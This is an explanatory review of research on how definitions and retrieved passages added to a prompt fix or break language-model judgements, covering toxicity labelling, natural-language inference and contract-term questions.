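# How misleading definitions and retrieved text lead language models to wrong judgements

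## What is added to the prompt, and how its effect is measured

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Companies and researchers use such models to make judgements, such as whether a comment is toxic or whether a contract clause covers a given case. They often add text to the prompt to help the model, such as a definition of "toxic", a note that another model wrote, or passages from a search. Any such addition is called *auxiliary text*. It usually helps, but a definition can be too wide, and a passage can be false or about something else. The model may then get a question wrong that it would have got right without the added text.

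### How a model reaches a verdict

The model computes probabilities for tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its judgement is the tokens it writes where the answer goes. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, trained a model to check claims against Wikipedia and mapped each verdict ("supports", "refutes", "not enough info") to a single output token, so the model classified a claim by writing one token. A chat model can instead write its answer in a fixed format. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, had nine models label online messages and ended every prompt by asking for one line with the label and one with a confidence from 0 to 100.

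The model receives the definition, the search results and the message it is judging as one sequence of tokens, and any of them can raise or lower the probability of a verdict. Without the definition or search results, the model relies on what it learned in training to judge the message. This verdict is its *no-context answer* (papers also call it zero-shot or closed-book).

Suppose a player in an online game writes "you play like a bot", and a moderator asks a model whether the message is toxic. Given no definition of toxicity, the model answers "toxic". The answer stays the same when the moderator defines toxicity as "any disruptive behaviour", but changes to "not toxic" when the definition is "attacks on a protected group", since bad players are not a protected group.

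| Definition in the prompt | Model's answer | If the game forbids insulting players | If the game forbids only hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | toxic | right | wrong |
| "any disruptive behaviour" | toxic | right | wrong |
| "attacks on a protected group" | not toxic | wrong | right |

The message is made up, but the definitions are close to real ones. Casanova and colleagues took their definitions from published datasets. One, from a Twitter hate speech dataset, excludes insults unless they target an identity group. Another, from a gaming dataset, covers sarcasm and veiled insults.

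### Where the added text comes from

Auxiliary text reaches the prompt by two routes, search and definition. *Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the search route. They cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. One network turned each chunk into a vector and another did the same for the question, and the system picked the chunks whose vectors had the largest inner product with the question's. A second model then read the question joined to each chosen chunk. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer was a weighted sum over the top few chunks:

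p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(chunk | question) × p(answer | question, chunk)

The first factor reflects how well a chunk matches the question. No factor stands for whether the chunk is true.

On the Natural Questions benchmark, the system matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 36.6% for the better of two much larger closed-book models, which answer from memory alone. The system also used its own memory, since it was still right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved chunk contained the answer. A simpler design drops the weighted sum and pastes the top passages into one prompt. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026), for instance, gave a small open model each question together with ten passages.

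In *definition-augmented prompting*, someone writes definitions into the prompt, so no search engine is needed. These definitions are of two kinds. A *label definition* states what an answer category means. For example, one prompt in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024) asks the model to treat a comment as toxic if it is rude or unreasonable and "likely to make individuals leave a discussion". A *term definition* states what a word in the input means, as when a prompt explains the name of a disease before the model reads a medical abstract.

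Researchers have described categories in words to classifiers with no training examples since at least 2008. Early prompts for large models also contained definitions, but researchers tended to try only one wording. Peskine, Korenčić and colleagues (2023) compared several in *Definitions Matter*. They asked GPT-3 (GPT-3.5, according to their limitations section) whether each of 823 tweets mentioned each of nine conspiracy theories. One prompt gave only the theory's name. Another added the definition from the human annotators' guidelines. A third added a definition that GPT-3 had written after seeing 25 tweets about the theory and 25 that were not. The definition came at the end of the general instructions, and the tweet followed as the user's message. Both kinds of definition helped on average, although for "Satanism" the generated definitions gave worse results than the name alone.

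More recent designs have a model do all the writing. In *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (2026), a strong model writes a definition for every label, plus "boundary rules" for labels that overlap. The system then reuses this text unchanged for all inputs, which saves money but also means that one error in a definition can affect many judgements.

*On-the-fly Definition Augmentation of LLMs for Biomedical NER* (Munnangi, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) adds definitions of terms to the prompt to help models pick out the names of diseases, chemicals and similar entities in biomedical text. The model first made a list of the names it found. A separate program linked phrases in the text to entries in a large medical vocabulary, and the model then received the definitions in a follow-up prompt, with an instruction to revise its list. These term definitions raised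 scores in most settings, but descriptions of the categories mostly lowered them in preliminary tests, so findings about one kind of definition may not hold for the other.

It also matters who wrote the definition and what it was based on. A *source definition* comes from the document or authority that governs the case, while a *self-written definition* is one the model writes from prior knowledge, without access to the source.

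### What can be wrong with it

The most usable list of faults in definitions comes from *Explaining novel senses using definition generation with open language models*, a study unrelated to judging. Fedorova, Kutuzov and colleagues (2025) trained models to write dictionary definitions of new word senses in Russian, Finnish and German, then sorted the mistakes. Some definitions had *fluency* issues, such as repetition or bad grammar. Some had *adequacy* issues: a factual mistake (calling a Eurasian jay a bird of the cat family), the wrong sense of the word, or a scope that was too broad (calling a jay "a small bird") or too narrow. Some were *circular*, such as "a table is a sort of a table".

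In the wrong-sense cases, the definition can be correct for the German word but wrong for the text, so checking it against a dictionary would not reveal the error. *Abbauen*, for example, can mean to reduce something or to dismantle it. One of the models gave "reduce" where the text was about taking down a market stall, and "remove" where it was about reducing.

The researchers checked definitions by hand and found adequacy issues in 37.5% to 87% of them, depending on the model and the language. This range leaves out one entry of 0.8%, which looks like a misprint. Each sample held only about 30 definitions and the models were small by present standards, so these rates are weak evidence of what a current large model would write in English. The categories of issues are more useful than the rates.

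Retrieved passages have some faults of their own. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) separates *untruthful* context, which contains false or misleading information, from *irrelevant* context, which distracts the model. A *distractor* is a passage that looks relevant but does not contain the answer. A *misleading passage* supports a wrong answer, whether through falsehood, omission or slant. Corrupting a passage's meaning seems to do much more harm than making it less useful. In *RAGStress* (2026), passages with corrupted meaning overturned 25–72% of the answers that were right with clean retrieval, while passages with reduced usefulness overturned fewer than 10%.

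All the faults can be compared using one contract. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in its Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report anyone who uses the Trademarks without permission. Under the contract's definition, this duty does not cover a third party trading under a name that resembles a listed one but is not itself in the exhibit. The faulty definitions below are invented.

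| Fault | What the prompt gives as the meaning of "Trademarks" | Answer for the unlisted name |
|---|---|---|
| False | the distributor's own brand names | no, by luck |
| Slightly wrong | the names listed in Exhibit B | depends on Exhibit B |
| Too broad | the listed names and any name resembling them | yes (wrong) |
| Too narrow | the first name listed in Exhibit A | no (right here) |
| Wrong sense | habits typical of a person | none follows |
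| Circular | the trademarks that this agreement covers | none follows |
| Off-target | the contract's definition of "Products" | none follows |
| True but incomplete | the names in Exhibit A, with a later amendment left out | no, unless the amendment added the name |

When no answer follows from the definition, the model is likely to fall back on the word's ordinary meaning, which leads to the wrong answer in this contract. The table also shows that a bad definition doesn't necessarily cause a wrong answer to every question. The too-narrow definition gives the right answer here but would give a wrong one about the second name on the list. A definition with the wrong scope can mislead only about cases between the stated boundary and the real one, so it will look harmless in an experiment whose questions are all far from the boundary.

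### Counting fixes and breaks

To measure the effect of auxiliary text, researchers ask a model the same question with and without it. A *flip* is any change in the answer. A flip from wrong to right is a *fix*, and a flip from right to wrong is a *break*. Casanova and colleagues call these "rescue" and "corruption". Irankhah and Arif call a break a "negative flip", a term they take from a 2021 paper on model updates. If there are more than two possible answers, a model can also flip from one wrong answer to another, which is neither a fix nor a break.

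The two rates that matter are conditional:

fix rate = P(right with text | wrong without text)

break rate = P(wrong with text | right without text)

A fix adds one right answer to the total and a break takes one away, and no other change affects the count. So over n questions:

accuracy with text = accuracy without text + (fixes − breaks) / n

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, uses the same identity for a neighbouring case, in which a model reconsiders its own answer with no new evidence, and also puts it in terms of the rates. If A is the accuracy before the change, then:

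change in accuracy = (1 − A) × fix rate − A × break rate

The more accurate the model already is, the fewer wrong answers the added text can fix and the more correct answers it can break. At A = 0.9, a break rate of 5% cancels a fix rate of 45%.

Average accuracy can therefore stay level while many answers change. Wu and Xiao put 761 questions about specially defined vocabulary to the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, which got 532 right with no definition. With a self-written definition in the prompt, the model fixed 86 answers and broke 79. Accuracy rose only from 69.9% to 70.8%, although more than a fifth of the answers had changed between right and wrong. The fix rate was 38% (86 of 229) and the break rate 15% (79 of 532). With the source definition, the model fixed 209 answers and broke 6, and accuracy rose to 96.6%.

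Accuracy can stay level because a model gets the same problems right, or because its corrections and new errors nearly cancel out. On a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, Zhang found that one model answered the same 533 correctly before and after revision. Another went from 1,220 correct answers to 1,216, after correcting 27 wrong answers and spoiling 31 right ones. An average can also rise while results for some questions get worse. Irankhah and Arif replaced an older keyword search method with three newer ones, each of which found relevant passages for more questions overall. When they counted only the top passage, the new methods still failed on between 8.6% and 37.5% of the questions for which the old one had succeeded.

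Some flips would occur with no added text, because a model that samples its answers can change them when asked again. In Wu and Xiao's test, a majority vote over ten fresh samples without any definition corrected 87 of the 229 errors, about as many as the self-written definition did.

### Right and wrong by which standard

All these counts require an answer key based on some standard of correctness. Wu and Xiao distinguish three kinds of error, each with its own standard. A *factuality* error contradicts world knowledge, and a *faithfulness* error contradicts the text in the prompt. They study a third kind, in which the answer is wrong only when judged against the full source document, part of which the model never saw. In the contract case, a model that sees only the reporting clause and answers "yes, report the similar name" is wrong because of Exhibit A, though its answer contradicts neither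 the clause nor ordinary English.

An answer can also meet one standard and fail another. In a *knowledge conflict*, the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. If a passage names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the answer "Sydney" is faithful to the passage but false. Whether a flip to "Sydney" counts as a break depends on whether the task was to report what the passage says or to name the correct capital.

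A model that follows a bad definition may be carrying out its instructions correctly. In the bot example, the model given the hate-speech definition applied it properly, and if the game forbids all insults, the fault is the moderator's. Casanova and colleagues describe the shifts they observed as consistent with literal application of the given criteria. They measure agreement with each dataset's labelling policy, not whether the policy is good. The label is still wrong for the moderator, so it makes sense to count it as a break, but the count alone doesn't show whether the definition or the model needs changing.

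Sometimes nobody has set a standard for the correct answer. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) argues that analysts used to have to define a category because human annotators needed to know what did and did not count. A language model will return plausible labels from the category's name alone, so an analyst can skip that step. One study of communal violence in India asked a model whether police had failed to act or intervene, without defining "intervention". In a borderline case under such a question, it is hard to see what would make a changed answer a correction rather than a new error.

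An answer key can also be wrong. Models drafted the questions and keys for Wu and Xiao's diagnostic tests, and the researchers had two models check 20 keys from each collection against the sources. Both checkers supported 18 of the 20 keys for the specially defined vocabulary and 13 of the 20 for contracts, but only 3 of the 20 for the jargon of Reddit communities. The 86 fixes and 79 breaks come from the specially defined vocabulary, so they are more reliable than similar counts from Reddit would be.

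## Experiments that change the definition of a label

To test how a label's definition affects a model's judgements, researchers keep the messages fixed and change only the definition. Casanova and colleagues did this with five human-labelled datasets: tweets labelled for hate speech, tweets labelled for offensive language (OLID), game chat (GameTox), comments on Fox News articles, and forum comments (Jigsaw). They gave each of nine models 1,000 messages from each dataset. The models judged the messages first with only the category's name, then with the dataset's own definition, then with definitions from other datasets. There were six definitions in total, one from each of the five datasets and one from CONDA, another collection of game chat.

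The two narrow definitions cover only attacks on people's identity, such as their race or religion. The two medium ones also cover ordinary insults and threats. The two broad ones also cover sarcasm, or any rude comment likely to drive someone out of a discussion.

| Definition in the prompt | Breadth | Accuracy | Answers changed | Flagging bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 80.3% | | |
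| the dataset's own | varies | 82.0% | 11.3% | reference |
| Twitter hate speech | narrow | 78.5% | 23.1% | −12.1 |
| Fox News hate speech | narrow | 82.6% | 17.5% | −7.2 |
| GameTox toxicity | medium | 79.6% | 15.4% | +0.5 |
| OLID offensive language | medium | 81.9% | 10.9% | +5.1 |
| Jigsaw general toxicity | broad | 81.1% | 9.2% | +8.8 |
| CONDA gaming toxicity | broad | 76.4% | 13.3% | +13.1 |

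Using the datasets' own definitions raised the score by less than two points compared with using no definition. Borrowed definitions averaged 80.3%, the same as with no definition. The worst of them lowered the score by about four points. The best, from Fox News, scored 0.6 points higher than the datasets' own definitions, and Casanova and colleagues take this as a sign that the "correct" definition is not always the best one to use.

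That comparison is uneven, though, because a definition does not count as borrowed on its home dataset. The 82.6% therefore leaves out the Fox News comments, on which the models do badly. The paper's appendix gives accuracy by dataset for six of the nine models, which allows a fairer comparison. A dash marks the home dataset.

| Messages | None | Twitter | Fox News | GameTox | OLID | Jigsaw | CONDA |
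|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News comments | 72.3 | 78.4 | – | 75.6 | 73.8 | 70.6 | 61.6 |
| GameTox chat | 90.2 | 85.0 | 87.2 | – | 90.9 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| Jigsaw comments | 70.5 | 73.0 | 75.5 | 75.8 | 77.4 | – | 70.4 |
| OLID tweets | 75.1 | 74.3 | 75.8 | 79.7 | – | 79.9 | 79.7 |
| Twitter hate speech | 90.1 | – | 88.7 | 89.1 | 84.4 | 85.7 | 80.8 |

On the four datasets tested with the borrowed Fox News definition, these six models averaged 81.8% with it and 81.5% with no definition. The paper's tables differ from one another by up to 0.7 points, so the 0.3-point gap is not meaningful. The CONDA definition lowered scores by about three points on average, while the GameTox definition raised them by about three points on datasets it was not written for.

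Casanova and colleagues also write that the choice of definition changes accuracy by 17 points and the choice of model by only 5, but the 17-point figure comes from the Fox News comments alone (61.6% to 78.4%). On the other four datasets, accuracy varies by 6 to 8 points across the borrowed definitions, so the definition matters about as much as the model, or somewhat more.

### Narrow definitions under-flag and broad ones over-flag

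The clearest result is the flagging bias in the last column of the first table. The models flagged too few messages under both narrow definitions and too many under both broad ones. Casanova and colleagues define flagging bias as the share of messages the model flags minus the share the annotators flagged, but their table sets the own-definition prompt as the reference, so the figures may be relative to that prompt instead.

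Changing the definition can raise or lower accuracy, depending on what the dataset's labels cover. GameTox counts insults between players as toxic, and the narrow Twitter definition lowered the six models' accuracy there by five points. The Fox News dataset counts only identity attacks, and the broad CONDA definition lowered their accuracy on it by almost eleven points. The same CONDA definition raised accuracy on the OLID tweets from 75.1% to 79.7%, because OLID also counts insults and swearing.

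The narrow definitions also changed more answers than the broad ones. Jigsaw's broad definition, which covers rude comments that make people leave, changed only 9.2% of answers, fewer than the datasets' own definitions did. This suggests that the models already apply the label "toxic" fairly broadly when given no definition.

### Fixes and breaks under borrowed definitions

Across all the prompts that added a definition or worked examples, the models fixed 34.8% of the answers they had got wrong without them. That figure combines good definitions, borrowed definitions and worked examples, so it doesn't measure how often the right definition fixes an error. The models fixed 51.8% of the errors they had first made with a confidence between 60 and 70, but 20.8% of those made with a confidence above 90.

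The accuracy of Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, only fell from 78.0% to 77.2% with the Twitter definition, even though roughly a third of its answers changed between right and wrong. The model corrected 73.7% of its errors, which added about 16 points to its accuracy (0.737 × 22), but it also changed 21.0% of its right answers to wrong ones, which lowered its accuracy by about 16 points (0.21 × 78).

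Casanova and colleagues conclude that the models easiest to correct are also the easiest to corrupt, but the link is loose across all nine models. The correlation between a model's overall fix rate and its average break rate under borrowed definitions, calculated from the paper's tables, is only about 0.3. Mistral-Small fits the conclusion well, with the highest fix rate and the highest single break rate. Llama-3.1-70B is hard to correct, with a fix rate of 31.3%, but still breaks more right answers than most. Mixtral has a slightly higher fix rate (34.6%) and a much lower break rate.

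Correct definitions can also lower a model's accuracy. In a side test on detecting irony and subjective sentences, the correct definition raised average accuracy from 65.1% to 68.5%, but accuracy fell by two to three points for three of the nine models.

### Swapped and false definitions

In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) used definitions that were plainly wrong, whereas every definition in the previous experiment was a reasonable account of something. They tested four models on four tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, sorting posts about mental health, detecting hate speech, and checking claims against evidence. The models are now old. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, and the others (LLaMA-3, Phi-3 and Mistral-7B) have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

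They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). For a yes-or-no task it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

where TP and TN count the right "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN the wrong ones. A score of 1 means every answer is right, 0 is no better than chance, and −1 means every answer is wrong. A model can't earn a high MCC by always giving the commonest answer, as it can with accuracy. A generalised form covers tasks with three or more labels.

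In the first test, the researchers moved definitions between labels. The inference task has three labels: *entailment* (the second sentence must be true if the first is), *contradiction* (it can't be true) and *neutral* (neither holds). In one example, the first sentence describes a doctor and her assistant looking through medical manuals, and the second describes a doctor studying. The right label is *neutral*. When the prompt gave the definition of *neutral* to the label *entailment*, LLaMA-3 answered *entailment*, as the prompt required.

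The averages differ considerably from this example. Three labels and three definitions can be mismatched in five ways. A model that followed the definitions exactly in all five, on equal numbers of each kind of question, would average an MCC of about −0.2. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the definitions in place and 0.74 with them moved, so it must have ignored the moved definitions most of the time. Mistral-7B fell from 0.51 to 0.48. Mohammadi and colleagues write at one point that models "generally prioritize the explicit definitions", which is hard to reconcile with these scores. GPT-4's scores fell proportionally further on hate speech (0.42 to 0.27) and mental health (0.35 to 0.17), but they stayed well above zero.

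The second test graded the definitions by how wrong they were.

| MCC on the inference task | Correct | Slightly incorrect | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.83 | declined to answer |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Phi-3 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The incorrect definitions, which Mohammadi and colleagues print in a figure, describe "entailment" as two sentences that can't both be true, "contradiction" as a second sentence that must be true, and "neutral" as sentences that always contradict each other. "Entailment" and "neutral" then mean nearly the same thing, and no label is left for a pair that is really neutral. GPT-4's refusal is a sensible response to this prompt. It refused only on this task. On the other three, it answered under incorrect definitions and did worse. LLaMA-3's score fell to 0.08, which is close to guessing, but it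 would have scored below zero if it had applied the definitions strictly.

The slightly incorrect set defines "entailment" as a second sentence that is *possibly* true, which covers most neutral pairs. GPT-4's score did not change. Mistral-7B scored 0.08 higher than with the correct definitions, but this is probably weak evidence about the effect of wrong definitions. In three separate tests with correct definitions, Mistral-7B scored 0.32, 0.40 and 0.51 on this task, so changes in wording and setup alone shifted its score by more than 0.08. All four models did best on the inference task when the prompt defined nothing (Mistral-7B scored 0.57), whereas on hate speech all four did better with the standard definitions.

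### Adding one clause at a time

Whole definitions differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which part changed the model's answers. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) broke 20 published definitions into 14 elements, wrote one fixed phrase for each element they used, and added the phrases to a short base definition. They then tested three small models on three hate-speech datasets. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags, and averaged it over the hateful and harmless classes.

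When a definition of hate speech listed protected attributes, adding that hate speech can be implicit and can work through irony or stereotypes raised Mistral's score on all three datasets. On HateCheck, a set of test sentences written to probe specific weaknesses, the score rose from 0.769 to 0.807. The same addition lowered Llama-3's score on all three datasets (from 0.797 to 0.774 on HateCheck) and barely changed Flan-T5's. Judging by the error counts, widening the category probably helped Mistral because it tended to miss hateful posts, and hurt Llama-3 because it already flagged too many harmless ones.

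Adding a clause to the definition also changed how models judged the cases the clause described. When the definition stated that offensive attacks on someone's personality or opinions are not hate speech, Mistral's errors on harmless but misleading sentences fell from 34.8% to 23.3%. Other errors were harder to reduce. Llama-3 misjudged about 94% of the sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it.

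The dataset's official definition gave the best score in only one of nine pairings of model and dataset in the first round of tests. On HateCheck, Llama-3 scored 0.848 with no definition and 0.767 with the official one. Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama-3 had seen HateCheck in training, which would inflate the score without a definition. Wording also affected scores. One dataset's official definition has the same elements as their base definition, yet Llama-3 scored 0.742 with the official text and 0.707 with theirs.

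In an earlier study, *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024) collected 493 definitions from more than 100 cultures and tried a few of them on Llama 3. For tweets in Levantine Arabic, the model reached an F1 of 0.32 with the definition that the dataset's creators cite, which comes from an American encyclopedia, and 0.74 with either Israel's or Syria's legal definition. The encyclopedia's definition lists more protected groups than the Syrian law, which mentions only race, so a literal reader should have flagged more tweets under it, but Llama 3 seems to have flagged far fewer. Its verdicts under the encyclopedia's definition matched those under each legal definition on just 55 hateful tweets, while its verdicts under any two legal definitions matched on 157 to 190.

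### Do models apply the definition or their own concept?

These results have two possible explanations. A model may apply whatever definition it receives, so a wrong definition produces wrong answers. Or it may rely mainly on the meaning of "toxic" or "entailment" that it learned in training, so the definition has only a limited effect. Two studies from November 2026 give the best evidence for each explanation.

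*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that language models apply definitions literally. Three recent models labelled the same texts under competing published definitions of six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech. Because any change of wording can change some answers, the models also labelled the texts under definitions that were reworded without changing the rules. For every concept and every model, switching between competing definitions changed more labels than rewording did. For protest, Gemma 4 changed 39.5% of its labels between competing definitions and 5.6% between rewordings.

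In individual cases, the models seem to follow the definition they are given. All three counted a demonstration by about a dozen people outside a high school as a protest when the definition required at least three participants, and rejected it when the definition required at least 50, citing the number. Models can make up their stated reasons afterwards, so the pattern of labels is stronger evidence. After a 2024 revision to one protest dataset's definition excluded labour strikes, Gemma 4 moved 264 texts from "include" to "exclude" and only 10 the other way.

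Hate speech labels changed the least, at 2.9% to 5.0%. But the models marked at most 3.3% of these posts as hate speech under any definition, so there were few borderline posts whose labels could change. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that the models have a fixed concept of hate speech. The study shows that definitions change labels, but it has no correct labels to compare them with, so it can't show whether the definitions improve them.

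In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report evidence that models rely on their own concept of a label rather than the definition they are given. They moved every definition to a different label, as Mohammadi and colleagues did. On news reports of protests, with labels such as "rally" and "march", Mistral-7B kept to the label's original meaning in 55.8% of cases and followed the moved definition in 10.8%. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B, tested on a smaller sample, kept to the original meaning in 57.0% and followed the moved definition in 24.5%. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, however, 65% of Mistral-7B's answers matched neither, which looks more like confusion than reliance on its own concept.

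These findings are compatible because the experiments change definitions in different ways. Moving the definition of "march" to the label "rally" conflicts with what the model has learned about the word "rally", even for the clearest cases. Changing the minimum size of a protest keeps the word's core meaning and affects only borderline cases. Mishra and colleagues point out that their test covers only the first kind of change. In a simple picture, the label's name gives each message a starting score, and the definition raises or lowers it. A small change in score can move messages near the boundary across it, but clear cases need a very large one. This would also explain why the models in Casanova and colleagues' experiment rarely fixed errors they had made with high confidence.

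Differences between models can't fully explain these results. Llama-3.3-70B mostly kept to the old meanings in Mishra and colleagues' tests, but in Casanova and colleagues' tests its accuracy ranged from 74.4% with CONDA's definition to 83.0% with the Fox News definition. It is less clear how a 2026 model would respond to fully swapped definitions, because Mamaev and colleagues did not test this.

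Models can also learn a swapped meaning if the prompt includes examples labelled to match it. When Mishra and colleagues added labelled examples to the prompt, Mistral-7B's F1 against the swapped definitions was about 0.02 with the old labels and between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the dataset, with the new ones. Someone who revises a definition but leaves old examples in the prompt may therefore see little change in the model's judgements.

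### Why a wrong definition can fit the labels better

If models have their own concept of a label, it is less surprising that a borrowed definition sometimes works better than the official one. This could happen for at least three reasons, and the experiments don't distinguish between them.

A dataset's official definition may not match how its annotators applied the labels. Annotators bring their own understanding to the task, and Casanova and colleagues suggest that another dataset's definition may fit the annotators' labels better. The Levantine tweets are a likely example, given where their definition came from.

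A borrowed definition can also cancel out a model's bias. If a model flags too much, a definition that is too narrow brings its judgements closer to the labels, even though it misstates the policy. The clause about implicit hate corrected the opposite bias in Mistral, which flagged too little. The same clause harms a model that already flags too much, as it did Llama-3.

Finally, when the category is rare, a model can raise its accuracy by flagging less. Only 5.8% of the tweets in the Twitter dataset are hate speech. If the samples kept that share, a model that never flagged anything would be right about 94% of the time, better than the six models did with any definition in the table above. Rarity can't fully explain the results, because toxic comments are also rare in Jigsaw, where the medium OLID definition did better than either narrow one.

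The rarity of toxic messages can change which definition gives the higher accuracy, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10 of 100 messages are toxic. With the official definition, a model catches all 10 but also flags 18 of the 90 harmless ones, so its accuracy is 82%. With a definition that is too narrow, it catches only 6 but flags nothing harmless, so its accuracy is 96%. If 50 of the 100 messages are toxic and the model errs at the same rates, its accuracy is 90% with the official definition and 80% with the narrow one.

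## Experiments that change where a term's definition comes from

The distribution agreement limits "Trademarks" to the names in Exhibit A, but its clause about reporting unauthorised use doesn't indicate this narrow meaning. Wu and Xiao asked GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, whether the distributor must report a similar name that is not on the list. The model answered wrongly when given only the clause and correctly when also given the definition.

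A system can supply a missing definition in at least three ways: by copying the contract's wording, by having a model paraphrase that wording, or by having the model generate its own definition. The last takes the least work, since nobody has to find the right page first, but it turns out to be the least useful.

### Three definitions of the same term

Wu and Xiao wrote multiple-choice questions about four kinds of text. The main set uses invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Of its 761 questions, 461 are about common words given a new meaning, 158 about made-up words, and 142 about words in their usual sense. The other sets draw on commercial contracts, the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities, and the documentation of a decentralised exchange, which is software for trading cryptocurrency.

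Two versions of DeepSeek Flash answered three of these sets under four conditions. The paraphrase in the table is a short explanation that a model wrote from the source. DeepSeek wrote the self-written definition from only the term and its general subject area. The brackets show fixes and breaks compared with no definition.

| Questions | No definition | Source definition | Paraphrase | Self-written definition |
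|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented vocabulary (761) | 69.9% | 96.6% (209 / 6) | 94.9% (196 / 6) | 70.8% (86 / 79) |
| Reddit glossaries (851) | 65.7% | 93.2% (243 / 9) | 79.0% (171 / 58) | 61.6% (82 / 117) |
| Exchange documentation (250) | 67.2% | 94.0% (70 / 3) | 76.0% (42 / 20) | 74.0% (40 / 23) |

On the invented vocabulary, DeepSeek made 229 errors with no definition, 222 with the self-written definition, and 26 with the source definition. The self-written definition fixed only slightly more errors than it introduced. More than a third of the 222 were errors that DeepSeek had avoided with no definition.

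Some of the 86 fixes probably had little to do with the definition's content. Of the questions DeepSeek first got wrong, it answered 61 correctly in all ten repeat runs with no definition.

The paraphrases worked nearly as well as the original definitions on the invented vocabulary, but on Reddit they turned 58 of the model's correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 9 for the community's own entries. The Reddit comparison favours the community's entries, though, because the model that drafted the questions and answer keys saw those entries, so the keys are likely to follow their wording. The same is true of the exchange questions. The invented vocabulary is the fairest of the three sets because its question writer saw examples of each term in use but not the definition.

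This set also puts self-written definitions at the greatest disadvantage, because Wu and Xiao designed most of its words to mean something a model would not expect. The result therefore applies to documents that use a word in a private sense, and leaves open how well self-written definitions work for ordinary vocabulary.

### Questions that word-matching cannot solve

A model might do well with a definition just by choosing the option that shares the most words with it. To test this shortcut, Wu and Xiao wrote a rule that does only that and makes no choice when options tie. The rule picked the keyed answer on 68.6% of 456 questions from the invented vocabulary when given the paraphrases, and on 6.7% when given the paraphrase of some other term.

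Of the 761 questions, the rule could not solve 180 from any of the three definitions. On these, DeepSeek's accuracy was 61.7% with no definition, 91.1% with the source definition and 88.3% with the paraphrase. With its own definition, DeepSeek scored 54.4%. Compared with having no definition, it corrected 15 answers but got 28 wrong that had been right.

There is good evidence that the self-written definition failed to help, but it is less certain that it lowered accuracy. If each of the 43 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 15 would occur about 7% of the time. The filter also puts self-written definitions at a disadvantage, because a correct definition will often share words with the right option, and the filter removes questions where that happens. But the source definition has the same disadvantage, and DeepSeek still got 91% right with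 it.

On the other 581 questions, the self-written definition did better, with 71 fixes and 51 breaks. The small overall gain therefore combines a gain on questions that word-matching can solve with a loss on questions it can't.

### Definitions in real contracts

Results were more mixed on real commercial contracts. GPT-5.6-terra answered 1,500 questions about them, first without and then with the definition extracted from the contract, and its accuracy rose from 78.7% to 84.0%. With the definition, it corrected 163 of its 320 errors, still got the other 157 wrong, and got 83 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. About a third of its errors with the definition were therefore new, a similar share to DeepSeek's when it used a definition it had written itself.

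Wu and Xiao had a model label the 157 errors that remained even with a correct definition. It attributed 53 to the term's usual meaning being used instead of the stated one, 39 to defects in the question, 35 to missing links to other parts of the contract, 15 to an inadequate definition and one to another cause. The other 14 got no label. Wu and Xiao call this analysis inconclusive because nobody checked whether the labels describe the real causes. As an example of how links matter, the definition of "Trademarks" refers to Exhibit A, and in one question they reviewed, the answer depended on an exhibit that had been blacked out. Nobody labelled the 83 breaks, and some of them may be random changes or faults in the answer key.

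The source definition worked far better on a separate set of 671 contract questions built around the definitions themselves. Accuracy was 77.2% with no definition, 90.3% with a paraphrase and 98.2% with the contract's original text. The original text led to the right answer on 55 questions where the paraphrase did not, and the reverse happened on only two. So a contract definition can prevent nearly all wrong answers when the question depends on the definition alone, but far fewer when it also depends on other parts of the contract.

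Many questions about contracts don't depend on definitions. Adding definitions raised accuracy by at most 1.1 points on ContractNLI, a public test of whether a contract supports a given statement, and changed the score by at most 0.3 points on a task of finding particular clauses. The sample of 1,500 questions over-represents hard cases, because Wu and Xiao drew equal numbers from five bands of difficulty. The error rate without a definition is 21.3% in the sample, but 13.2% when weighted to match the full pool of 6,529 questions.

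Ordinary search often misses the definition a question depends on. In Wu and Xiao's retrieval tests, which gave the model eight passages per question, those passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time. A search engine retrieves passages that resemble the question, and a contract's definitions clause may have little in common with a question about reporting duties.

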